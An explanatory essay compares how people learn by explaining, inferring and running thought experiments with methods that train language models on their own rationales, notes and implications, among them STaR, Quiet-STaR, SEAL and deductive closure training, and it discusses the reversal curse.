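Computer scientists had a version of self-explanation before psychologists did. In explanation-based learning, which Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli set out in a 1986 paper, a program receives a single example, a definition of the concept it illustrates and a set of rules about the domain. Suppose the definition of a cup is something stable that a person can lift and drink from, and the example is a lightweight red object with a flat bottom, a handle and a hollow top, owned by Edgar. The program proves from its rules that the object meets the definition. The proof uses the weight, flat bottom, handle and hollow top but not the colour or owner, so the program drops those two details and obtains a general description of cups from one example. It can do this only because its rules already imply the answer. Chi and colleagues pointed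 out that their students, by contrast, did not fully understand Newton's laws when they began explaining. Explaining improved their understanding of the laws themselves.

Explanations can direct what neural networks learn. In *Tell Me Why!* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. The odd object might be the only one of its colour or shape, so the agent had to compare them all. Agents that received only rewards struggled, but those that also had to predict a sentence explaining why a choice was right or wrong learned the task. When colour and shape both identified the right object during training, the explanations determined which of the two the agent used later.

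The sentences came from the researchers' program and gave the network a lot of outside information, so the experiment is closer to a lesson from a teacher than to self-explanation. It still suggests that, for networks as well as people, producing an explanation can draw attention to a pattern the learner would otherwise miss.

### STaR: keeping the explanations that lead to right answers

In *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write its own explanations. The method needs a large set of questions with known answers and a few rationales written by people.

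1. The model tries every question, writing a rationale before its answer. The handful of human rationales in the prompt show it how.
2. A program compares the answers with the key. If an answer is right, it keeps the rationale.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale arrives at that answer, the program keeps it but removes the hint, as if the model had reasoned its way there unaided.
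4. The researchers fine-tune the model on everything that was kept. Each time, they start from the original weights, to prevent the model from building on the quirks of earlier rounds.
5. The new model tries the questions again, and the cycle repeats until its scores stop rising.

One question is what someone could use to carry a small dog, and the options include a swimming pool, a basket and a back garden. A useful rationale is that the answer must be able to hold a dog and baskets are made to hold things, so the answer is the basket. The model already had these facts from pretraining, but training on the rationale makes it more likely to combine such facts before it answers the next question.

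The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, using five-option common-sense questions. GPT-J answered 36.6% correctly when prompted with examples of reasoning and given no further training. Fine-tuning it on the correct answers alone raised this to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without the hints. The full method reached 72.5%, nearly matching a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned on the answers. On a harder set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on answers gave 5.8% and STaR 10.7%, both very low by today's standards.

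The most useful comparison is between the STaR model, at 72.5%, and the model that answers directly, at 60.0%, because both learned from the same answer key. The extra 12.5 points came from the rationales, but not all of that gain is lasting. The STaR model also writes a rationale before each test answer, so some of the difference comes from thinking during the test.

With five equally likely options, a pass or fail grade gives less than one bit of information. After a wrong answer, the hint also shows which of the four remaining options is right, which adds up to two bits. Over about 9,700 training questions, the whole answer key comes to roughly 22,600 bits, or less than three kilobytes, which is tiny next to the information in the weights. The key contains no reasoning and only selects among rationales that the model was able to write.

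The answer key also checks only the final answer, so the program keeps flawed rationales that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons properly on 40% of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses right on a fifth of the remaining 60%, which is 12% of all questions. The program then keeps rationales for 52% of the questions, and nearly a quarter of those rationales are flawed. With two options, 43% would be flawed. Lucky guesses would be rare if the answers were whole numbers. Zelikman and colleagues name the keeping of flawed rationales as a limitation of their method.

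Steps 2 and 3 have a good human parallel. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-year-olds solved problems and then explained either the correct solution or their own. Those who explained the correct solution improved much more, while those who explained their own did no better than children who explained nothing, because they spent their time justifying mistakes. Two other experiments found the same advantage for explaining correct answers. STaR avoids the same problem by discarding rationales for wrong answers and having the model explain the right ones instead.

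STaR also discards failed explanations, which the children could have learned from. A person who tries and fails to explain how a zip works learns that they don't understand it. When GPT-J failed to reach the right answer even with the hint, the program deleted the attempt, so it had no effect on the model's weights. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that explaining why a common wrong answer is wrong, as well as why the right one is right, can teach more than explaining right answers alone, but STaR has no step for explaining wrong answers.

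Later methods replace the answer key with the model's own most common answer and keep the rationales that agree with it, so the training uses no outside information about which answers are correct.

### Writing the reasoning behind existing text

Most text has no questions and answers, but like the passage about the septum, it leaves out steps. A mathematics page might state only that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The reasoning is that n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A model trained on the statement alone learns a fact, but adding the reasoning may also teach it a way of proving other facts.

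Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had a model write out the missing thoughts behind passages of mathematical text, then continued pretraining a small model on the thoughts and the text together. The small model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of the original text alone.

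This result depended on thoughts written by a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, so the small model was learning from a teacher as well as from the text, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper also describes a version without a strong teacher. The model guesses the thoughts behind each passage, trains on its guesses together with the passages, and then uses its new weights to guess better ones. Its performance improved over successive rounds. That version is closer to a student explaining a textbook to herself, and it bears more directly on whether models can learn by thinking.

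*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) applied the idea on a larger scale, with up to 100 billion tokens of text and added reasoning. It reports that the reasoning made pretraining about three times as efficient in its use of text. Here too, the reasoning came from models that others had already trained to reason.

Other methods use the text itself as the checker. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write a short thought as it read each passage, and rewarded thoughts that made the next words easier to predict. In *RLP* (2025), Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia used a similar reward:

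reward = log₂ P(next text | text so far, thought) − log₂ P(next text | text so far)

Suppose a page is about to state that n² + n is even. The model gives the word "even" a probability of 1/8 without a thought and 1/2 after writing out the factorisation n(n + 1). The reward is the increase in log probability, −1 − (−3) = 2 bits. An irrelevant thought that left the probability unchanged would earn zero, and a misleading thought that lowered it would earn a negative reward. The average reward over many passages measures how much the thoughts add to the usable information about what comes next, as Xu and colleagues defined that term.

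Quiet-STaR training on web pages selected for their mathematical content raised a seven-billion-weight model's score from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, though the model was not trained on either set of questions. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method raised a small Qwen model's average score on mathematics and science tests by 17%. These gains are modest, but no one had to supply an answer key, because the models wrote their own explanations and the training checked them against existing text, which is plentiful.

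A text is a bad check on a model's thoughts when it contains an error, because the reward favours thoughts that lead to the error and the model learns to justify it. Most web pages, unlike school textbooks, are not edited, so developers choose which text to use. Yang and colleagues describe a data set called FineWeb-Edu, whose makers used a language model's ratings of educational value to cut 1.3 trillion tokens of web text to 280 billion. A model trained on the selected text scored 12% better on a broad test of knowledge and 24% better on a test of school science than one trained on unselected text. The choice of text is an outside signal, even though a model made the ratings, because people wrote the pages.

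### Students and models compared

The five questions show how similar these procedures are and where they differ:

| | Pupils prompted to explain | STaR | Reasoning behind existing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the learner receive? | A correct text and questions about it | Questions, a few sample rationales and an answer key | Human text and, in the strongest results, a better model's reasoning |
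| What did it generate? | Inferences linking sentences to each other and to what the pupil knew | Rationales, some written with the answer in view | Thoughts that could have led to the text |
| What was the checker? | The pupil's own judgement and later sentences | The answer key | How well a thought predicts the text, or nothing |
| Did the gain last? | For a week or so in some studies; little evidence beyond that | Yes, in the weights, though the model still reasons before answering | Yes, in the weights |
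| Did it transfer? | Yes, to questions that the text did not answer | Yes, to new questions of the same kind | Yes, from web text to test problems |

In all three columns, the learner makes implicit steps explicit. Most of the content comes from the material and what the learner already knows. The pupils who read the circulation text combined its sentences with each other and with common sense, and GPT-J combined a question about a dog with facts about baskets. In both cases, the result is in a form that is easier to use on the next problem. People and models are quite similar in this respect.

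The models look better on lasting gains because developers stored the results by fine-tuning, while the students had to rely on memory. The models also learned from thousands of rationales, compared with a few dozen explanations per student from one or two sessions. The table therefore does not show that thinking itself has a more durable effect on models than on people.

Pupils and STaR also get their corrections from different sources. A pupil with a wrong idea about the heart can keep reading, notice a conflict and revise the idea. The pupils who explained the most did well even though nearly a third of their explanations were wrong. STaR has no further text that could expose a wrong rationale, so it relies heavily on the answer key, and a wrong rationale that reaches the right answer goes into the training set and stays there. Methods that use existing text are closer to the pupil's situation,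 because the next sentence can provide evidence against a bad thought.

The first row matters most for the claim about self-training. In nearly all the experiments on self-explanation, people learned from new material, and explaining helped them get more out of it. The comparison groups had the same text, so the difference between the groups does measure something the explainers did in their heads. But the experiments do not show people improving round after round with nothing new to read, as a model in a closed loop would have to. In the study where people explained with nothing in front of them, the one about zips and toilets, they gained a more accurate idea of how little they understood.

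## Having the learner work out what its knowledge implies

A learner can get more out of a text by explaining it, and also by working out what follows from it. Someone can believe P and "if P then Q" without believing Q. For example, a driver may know that a car park is off limits on Wednesdays and that today is Wednesday, and still head there.

Lombrozo gives a harder example. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that your neighbour Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though few people see this at once. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah. That means everyone loves someone, so everyone loves everyone, including Trump and Harris. Each step is easy, but the learner has to use the first premise twice, and the second use depends on what the first use established.

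### More time for people

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone who can add and subtract already knows enough to work out the right answer.

Lombrozo reports that people who spend longer on trick problems like this one are more likely to get them right. That is what we would expect if thinking produces the answer, but people who take longer may also be more careful or better at arithmetic.

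Later work gives the claim only partial support. In the 2023 paper that Lombrozo cites, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick reported dozens of studies centred on the bat-and-ball problem. They found that people often keep the wrong answer after further reflection, and that many stick to it even when they see simple arithmetic that contradicts it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer quickly while holding something else in memory, then answer again with no time limit. Many of those who were right the second time had already been right the first time. Extra time does help some people correct a wrong answer, but it probably explains less of the difference between fast and slow solvers than it first seems to.

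### Facts that a model can state in only one direction

Language models can fail to draw much simpler inferences. In 2023, GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent 33% of the time. The reversal curse is the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B" when a model has learned the fact in only one order.

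GPT-4's training text surely mentioned Cruise more often than his mother, so the celebrity questions are a flawed test. The researchers also fine-tuned models on facts about people who do not exist. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, GPT-4 made up names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have met the facts before. For example, one fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first for some people, and the description always came first for others. When the researchers gave a model the second half of a sentence and asked for the first half, the right answer was no more likely than random words.

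The same models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt, but fine-tuning them on a sentence did not teach them its reverse.

Some sentences can't be reversed, as "Anna is a doctor" does not imply that a doctor is Anna. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse using a relation and its inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of". It warns that a test that simply swaps A and B may reward a model for an invalid inference.

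The cause seems to be the order in which models read. A model trained to predict the next word learns to predict the description from the name that comes before it, but nothing trains it to predict the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. Training on forward facts fills in one block of a weight matrix, but reverse questions depend on another block, which stays at zero. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks from the words on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, which predicts the next word, scored 0%.

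Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names left intact.

Work from 2026 mostly explains the reversal curse and reduces it under controlled conditions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models fail because of word order, not because they cannot grasp inverse relations. Models that saw facts in both orders during training answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that hiding words during training and having the model fill them in also reduces the curse, but the model still seems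 to store the two directions as separate facts. When training never required the model to predict the first name in the sentence, accuracy on the reverse question was 0%.

These experiments don't show how often the leading models of 2026 still fail. Many of the facts people ask about appear in both orders on the web, and a model that reasons before answering may work around the problem. Asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it could list famous actors and their mothers, and may write her name next to Tom Cruise's. If the person is obscure, it may never list the right name.

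### Why short steps beat a direct guess

Reasoning step by step also helps a model connect facts that it learned separately. Ben Prystawski and colleagues, whose work Lombrozo summarises, trained models on data with different statistical structures and compared direct answers with answers reached through intermediate steps. The steps helped when the training data came in local clusters, where closely related things appeared together but distantly related things did not.

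Suppose that half the towns in a country lie on an old mountain railway. Railway guides give each town's altitude, and 90% of the towns on the line are high up, compared with 10% of the others. Weather reports show that 80% of high towns get heavy snow, compared with 20% of low ones. No page mentions both the railway and snow, and the two are connected only through altitude. How likely is a town on the line to get heavy snow?

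A model that answers directly has never seen the two things together, so the best it can do is give the overall rate of heavy snow. Half of all towns are high up, which makes this

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

A model that first considers the town's altitude can use both sets of pages:

P(snow | on the line) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The second answer is the correct probability. If the model guesses "snow" for towns on the line and "no snow" for the rest, it will be right 74% of the time instead of 50%. The average penalty falls from 1 bit to about 0.83, so the intermediate step adds about 0.17 bits of usable information per question, even though the model has read nothing new.

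The example also shows when steps don't help. If travel pages often discussed snow on the railway, a direct answer would do just as well. If the model wrongly believed that 90% of towns on the line were low, the steps would give 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is worse than a guess.

Lombrozo notes that step-by-step reasoning probably works for several reasons, some of which may have no human counterpart. One reason concerns the network's design. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) cite a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve more kinds of problems if they can write intermediate steps than if they must answer directly.

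Kempt and Lavie also discuss an objection from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that language models cannot strictly deduce anything. They say people expect the world to work in certain ways and can rule out claims that conflict with those expectations, while a model has only the statistics of its data. Kempt and Lavie reply that models do correct themselves and gain information from their own words, though differently from human reasoners. The railway example needs only roughly correct probabilities, not strict deduction. But a model's conclusions then lack the guarantee that a valid deduction gives, which matters more once a developer stores them.

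### Training on the consequences of the news

A model that infers the snow on the railway in one conversation will have to infer it again in the next. A developer can make such inferences last by having the model read a document and write down what follows from it, then fine-tuning the model on what it wrote. In 2024, Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed training on the implications of a fact, and several groups have since tested versions of the idea.

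Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 plausible but mostly invented news items for *New News*, 15 in each of five fields, from mathematics to world events. Each item came with five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and the answer to one of its questions is the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) × 4 = 28. The item does not state this answer.

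Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights or more answered such questions well when the item was in the prompt, but badly after fine-tuning on the item alone. The researchers then had each model write its own study material in one of three ways. The model could paraphrase the item, write about its implications, or write questions about it and answer them with the item in view. The researchers fine-tuned the model on this material, adding the original item to the set of paraphrases. They left the item out of the prompt, so the model had to learn to answer without it. They cite the 1994 study of pupils reading about blood circulation as one of their inspirations.

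Training on questions and answers worked best. After this training, the larger models did almost as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the item in the prompt. The models improved less in the other three fields. Training on written implications also helped, but training on paraphrases did little.

The training had almost no effect when the news item stayed in the conversation ahead of each question and answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 with the item in view and 0.25 without it. The training penalty is then about 0.01 bits with the item and 2 bits without it, so only training without the item changes the weights much. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing, and it resembles the problem of a student who practises with the book open. They point out that textbooks and scientific papers often define a term and then use it, which may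 make them poor training material for the same reason.

The test results probably overstate what the models learned, because the researchers reported the best of several versions of each model saved during training, and the models could reason before choosing an answer. Training may have stored only the news item, in a form the models could use to work out its consequences during the test.

### SEAL: rewarding useful notes

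In those experiments, people decided what kind of notes the model should write. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write better notes. Their method, SEAL, trains the model on its notes in an inner update, then gives an outer reward based on how much the notes helped. They used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a large set of short texts with questions and answers.

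1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. In the inner update, the researchers fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers against SQuAD's own.
4. The model writes five lists per passage, and the researchers keep the one whose copy scored highest. This choice is the outer reward.
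5. After 50 passages, the researchers fine-tune the original model on the 50 winning lists, so that it writes more lists like them. They then repeat the whole process once.

They tested the result on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The model learned one passage at a time in one test and all 200 together in the other. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passage.

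| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning the model on a passage barely helped it answer questions. Adding implications that the model had written itself to the training text raised its score by 6.2 points in the first test, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 7.3. After that, the model learned slightly more from its own implications than from those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

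The outer reward is an outside signal, because people wrote the questions and answers, but it carries little information. Choosing the best of five lists supplies at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so 100 choices supply at most about 232 bits, none of which concern the test passages. The model learned from these choices how to write notes, but it still had to read each new passage to get its content.

Much of the gain did not need reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways and 49.3% when asked for a long list of implications. Both scores were higher than the 47.0% it reached after learning to write better implications. Reinforcement learning improved these two methods too, and raised rewriting to 55.6%.

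Rewriting did best here, yet paraphrasing barely helped in *New News*. This is probably because most SQuAD questions can be answered with facts stated in the passage, so training on several wordings of those facts helps. The *New News* questions require working out what follows from an item, and a paraphrase of the addiplication rule, for example, contains no worked sums. SEAL's scores are therefore better evidence that a model can make stated facts easier to retrieve than that it can store new conclusions.

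When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages, keeping the changes from each, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The method does nothing to protect old knowledge. Testing a single set of notes also takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and answering, which is slow compared with most reinforcement learning.

A successor, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, January 2026), gave the model more freedom. It let Qwen3-8B write its own instructions for making notes and choose some of the training settings. It also left the passage out of the fine-tuning, so the model learned about it only through its own text. With a record of its best and worst earlier instructions, the model peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for a human-written instruction to rewrite the passage. The model's instructions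 soon became very similar to one another, and the record seems to have sped this up. On this evidence, a model can learn to take useful notes but does not yet find a better way to study than a person can suggest in one sentence.

### How close this comes to human learning by thinking

The document comes from outside the model, so this is not a closed loop. But the model should be compared with one trained on the document alone, just as the pupils who explained the circulation text have to be compared with those who read it twice. The gain over that model comes from processing the document. The document supplies P, the weights already hold many facts of the form "if P then Q", and the model writes down Q. Training uses no answer key to choose which notes to keep unless the developer adds a step like SEAL's outer reward. The result then goes into the weights, so the gain lasts, unlike GPT-4's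 correction of its arithmetic. No other kind of training on a model's own outputs discussed so far has all these features, so this one may be the closest counterpart to a person who thinks over what they have read.

One reason for doubt is that the method partly repairs a weakness that people have to a lesser degree. Someone who reads that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" can usually say who composed it. Models need to see a fact restated many times before they can use it freely, and Park and colleagues generated 1,024 short conversations for every news item. Some of what looks like thinking over a text may therefore give a model what a person gets from plain reading.

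The model could already answer most of the questions before this training with the document in its prompt. Fine-tuning on its notes moves that ability into the weights, so on this view the model is memorizing an answer, not discovering one. Memorizing and discovering are hard to separate in people too, since the driver who works out where to park also remembers it. Some evidence suggests that the training can do more than copy. Zweiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andrew Lampinen and others in which models trained on implications sometimes did better than models with the original facts in the prompt.

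The notes can also include claims that don't follow from the source text. For an invented news item about a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat, a small Qwen model wrote that the virus might upset the balance of microbes in soil and water. That is a reasonable worry, but the item doesn't imply it. A person who had the same thought would probably remember it as a guess. The model is trained on it in the same way as any other sentence, so it keeps the claim without a record of where it came from.

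## Using thought experiments to expose conflicting beliefs

A learner can sometimes discover that a belief is false without new evidence, because it conflicts with something else they believe. Thought experiments can expose such conflicts. In 1638, Galileo published a famous thought experiment against Aristotle's view that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones.

1. Heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. This is the belief under test, and it comes from past experience of things like stones and feathers.
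2. Suppose, then, that a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4.
3. Tie the two stones together. The small one holds the large one back and the large one pulls the small one along, so the pair falls at a speed between 4 and 8. This premise comes from past experience, for example of walking hand in hand with someone slower.
4. The pair weighs more than the large stone alone. This comes from past experience of lifting things.
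5. By steps 1 and 4, the pair falls faster than 8.
6. The pair cannot fall both slower and faster than 8, so at least one premise is false.
7. Galileo gives up step 1 and concludes that all bodies would fall at the same speed if no air slowed them.

The contradiction does not show which premise is wrong, so step 7 needs more support. Suppose that speed depends only on weight, and that a heavier body never falls more slowly than a lighter one. Then the pair cannot fall more slowly than the large stone. But by step 3, the pair must fall more slowly than the large stone if the two stones have different speeds, so their speeds must be equal.

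However, Galileo's test doesn't rule out the possibility that speed depends on density rather than weight, so that lead falls faster than wood whatever the size of the pieces. A lead ball tied to a wooden one has an average density between the two, so the pair would fall at a speed between the two, as step 3 requires. Galileo held a view of this kind as a young man, but it is false. In 1971 an astronaut dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, where there is no air, and they landed together.

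### Where the new knowledge comes from

Philosophers disagree about what someone learns from the two stones and where the knowledge comes from. John Norton thinks a thought experiment is simply an argument. Its premises come from experience, and the stones and string make it vivid without adding support. On his view, people learn something new by drawing an inference that nobody had drawn before, as the driver does by putting together the day and the parking rule.

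The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments: two sides in a dispute sometimes use the same thought experiment to support opposite conclusions. If a thought experiment is just an argument, the two sides must have had different thought experiments in mind and talked past each other. If one thought experiment can support several arguments, it is hard to see how it could be identical to any of them. A defender of Norton could accept that the thought experiments were different and reply that the two sides disagreed about a premise, which is an ordinary kind of dispute.

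Tamar Gendler thinks the imagery contributes to what people learn. A follower of Aristotle who reads the seven steps can escape the contradiction, for instance by claiming that two stones on a string are neither one body nor two and so have no definite speed. This is logically possible but very hard to believe while picturing the stones. Gendler thinks the new knowledge comes from what the picture draws out, which is much like Mach's "instinctive knowledge". *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* offers some support, describing a study in which people predicted friction wrongly when they reasoned abstractly and correctly when they imagined pushing the object.

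James Robert Brown argues that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, let the mind grasp a law of nature directly, much as some mathematicians believe they grasp facts about numbers. On his view, the knowledge comes from the laws themselves and not from past experience. Few philosophers accept this, partly because thought experiments that seem compelling can be wrong. For example, the Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite, because a spear thrown at its edge would either fly on or hit something beyond. But space could be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no ends.

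Thomas Kuhn thinks a thought experiment teaches learners about their own concepts. One of his examples, also from Galileo, compares a ball dropped straight down with a ball that rolls down a smooth slope from the same height. The dropped ball reaches the bottom first, so it seems faster. But both balls are moving at the same speed when they get there, so neither seems faster. People use "faster" for both average speed and speed at a given moment, and they don't notice until they meet a case like this one, where the balls differ in one but not the other. Kuhn thinks such a case also teaches something about nature, because the muddled concept contained a false expectation about how things move.

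None of this shows which belief to give up when two conflict. *On the very idea of a thought experiment* (Goffi and Roux, 2011) treats thought experiments as tests of consistency that lead the thinker to look for the weakest link among their beliefs. This works only if the thinker notices the conflict and correctly judges which link is weakest.

### Adults who contradict themselves

A ball hangs from the ceiling of a train that moves at a steady 100 miles an hour. If the ball drops, it keeps moving with the train and lands directly below where it hung. Many people say it would land further back, because they think the ball starts to lose the train's motion once nothing holds it. Medieval scholars had a similar theory, in which a moving object carries a force, called impetus, that gradually runs out.

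In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev (2020) asked 575 adults four questions like this one. He then asked four questions that draw on what people remember feeling, such as whether someone standing at the equator would need to brace against the Earth's spin. Nearly everyone knows they would not. Finally, he repeated the first four questions. Participants received no new data about moving objects.

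The adults averaged 2.32 correct answers out of four on the first set and 3.29 on the second, so many of them contradicted themselves within a few minutes. They were also more confident about the second set, by 3.88 to 3.43 on a five-point scale. What happened next depended on which of three groups they were in:

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions only | 2.37 | 2.43 |
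| Told beforehand to consider how the new answers bore on the old ones | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| Read a statement of what the new answers implied | 2.23 | 2.61 |

The people who only answered the questions did not revise their beliefs, although their own answers had just refuted those beliefs. The other two groups improved by only about 0.4 of a question, and many people still missed the point. Of those who read the statement, 74% agreed with it, but they answered only 65% of the final questions correctly.

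Bascandziev argues that the participants were not simply trying to please him, since people who did not understand the connection could have changed their answers in either direction. But the instructions may have suggested which direction was right. The second group read that the new problems would improve their understanding, which suggested that they should trust their new answers, and the third group read the correct physics. Because both groups received these outside signals, the study is stronger evidence that people fail to notice conflicts unaided than that they resolve them by thinking alone. It also tested everyone in one sitting, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

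*Thought Experiments as an Error Detection and Correction Tool* (2024), a larger study with the same design, ran two experiments with 1,149 people. It varied how far they went in relating their answers to each other and drawing conclusions from them, and this determined how much they revised. The answers they reached also depended on whether they imagined forces on their own bodies or on other objects. These results partly support Norton and Kuhn, because picturing the scenes was not enough, but they are also consistent with Gendler's point, because what people pictured made a difference.

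### Children and a grain of rice

Many six-year-olds believe that a single grain of rice weighs nothing. They also know that a bag of rice weighs something and that adding zeros gives zero. Those two facts imply that a grain weighs something, so the children already have the premises for the kind of argument Norton describes.

In *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, Bascandziev and Carey (2022) studied 119 children aged about six and seven. They balanced a card on a stack of lolly sticks. For 59 children, an experimenter added grains of rice to one side until the card toppled. This took about nine grains on a stack six sticks wide, four on three sticks, and one on a single stick. The other 60 children saw the card and sticks but only imagined adding the rice.

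The imagined experiment came out much like the real one. The children guessed that the card would need about 17 grains on six sticks, nine on three sticks and three on a single stick. These guesses were too high, but they correctly decreased with fewer sticks. All 60 children said the card would topple eventually. With the single stick, 51 said one grain would be enough, though more than half had just said that a grain weighs nothing.

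Before the experiments, 28 of the 60 children who imagined the rice said that a grain weighs something, and 48 said so afterwards. Among those who saw the real rice, the number rose from 25 to 48 out of 59. Both groups also became somewhat more likely to say that a tiny piece of playdough or a grain of sugar weighs something. But few children in either group gave the general reason, that everything made of matter has weight, and the number who did hardly rose.

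None of the children argued from the bag of rice, and none remarked on the conflict between their old belief and what they had imagined, even when the researchers asked them to compare their answers. Bascandziev and Carey conclude that the children learned by running the experiment in their heads and treating the result as data, which fits Gendler's account better than Norton's or Kuhn's. But an adult helped them by choosing the thinner and thinner stacks and by asking any child who doubted the single stick whether some piece of wood could ever be thin enough. The study also had no group that simply answered the questions twice.

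Two other studies help fill that gap. *The Mind Lab*, a preprint, compared 100 children aged about seven who learned physics from thought experiments, learned it from real experiments, or had no lesson. Only the two groups with lessons improved, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But if the groups were about equal in size, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation, so it does not show that the two methods are equally good.

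In *Learning from thought experiments in early childhood*, Bascandziev, Brod and colleagues (2025) studied 70 children aged six to nine without giving them any feedback. Many children think that a heavy object pushes aside more water than a large one. The researchers had some of the children imagine an extreme case that drew on something they already knew, that two objects cannot be in the same place at once. This might help because a hollow box almost as big as the tank, for instance, would leave the water almost no room if held under it, however light the box was. The children who imagined an extreme case did better than a control group, both on problems like the one they had studied and on quite different ones. Of these studies, this one best tests learning without new observations, but the researchers still chose the case to imagine.

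Some learners may be better than others at noticing a conflict. *Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory* reports that children whose pupils widened more and whose responses slowed more after a wrong prediction gave up a mistaken theory sooner. Those children had seen evidence against their predictions. In the thought experiments, the evidence came from people's own answers, and most people needed someone else to present the two conflicting beliefs together.

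### Checking a model's claims against each other

Language models also give answers that cannot all be right. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50%, but at 70% if the wind is from the west and 90% if it is not. The overall chance has to lie between 70% and 90%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested several models this way and found that they were typically much less consistent than a standard statistical program trained on the correct probabilities.

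A developer can use a program to look for conflicts among a model's claims and then train the model on the claims that remain. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues named their method in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) after the deductive closure of a set of statements, which is everything that follows from them.

1. The model writes a number of claims, called seeds. Developers can supply trusted facts as seeds instead.
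2. For each seed, the model writes some claims that the seed implies and some that contradict it.
3. The model estimates the probability that each claim is true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt to show it how.
4. A program considers every way of marking the claims true or false. If the seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false. The program discards markings that break this rule and picks the most probable of the rest.
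5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the claims marked true. For tests of fact-checking, they also train it to label the others false.

Suppose the seed is that Emperor Meiji was the last emperor of Japan, and the model thinks this 60% likely. It writes an implication, that Japan has had no emperor since Meiji, and gives it 10%. It also writes a contradiction, that Meiji's son succeeded him, and gives it 90%. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives

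0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006

If the seed is false, the other two can take their likelier values, which gives

0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324

The program therefore marks the seed false, although the model had rated it more likely true than not. The adults in Bascandziev's first group did not make this comparison on their own.

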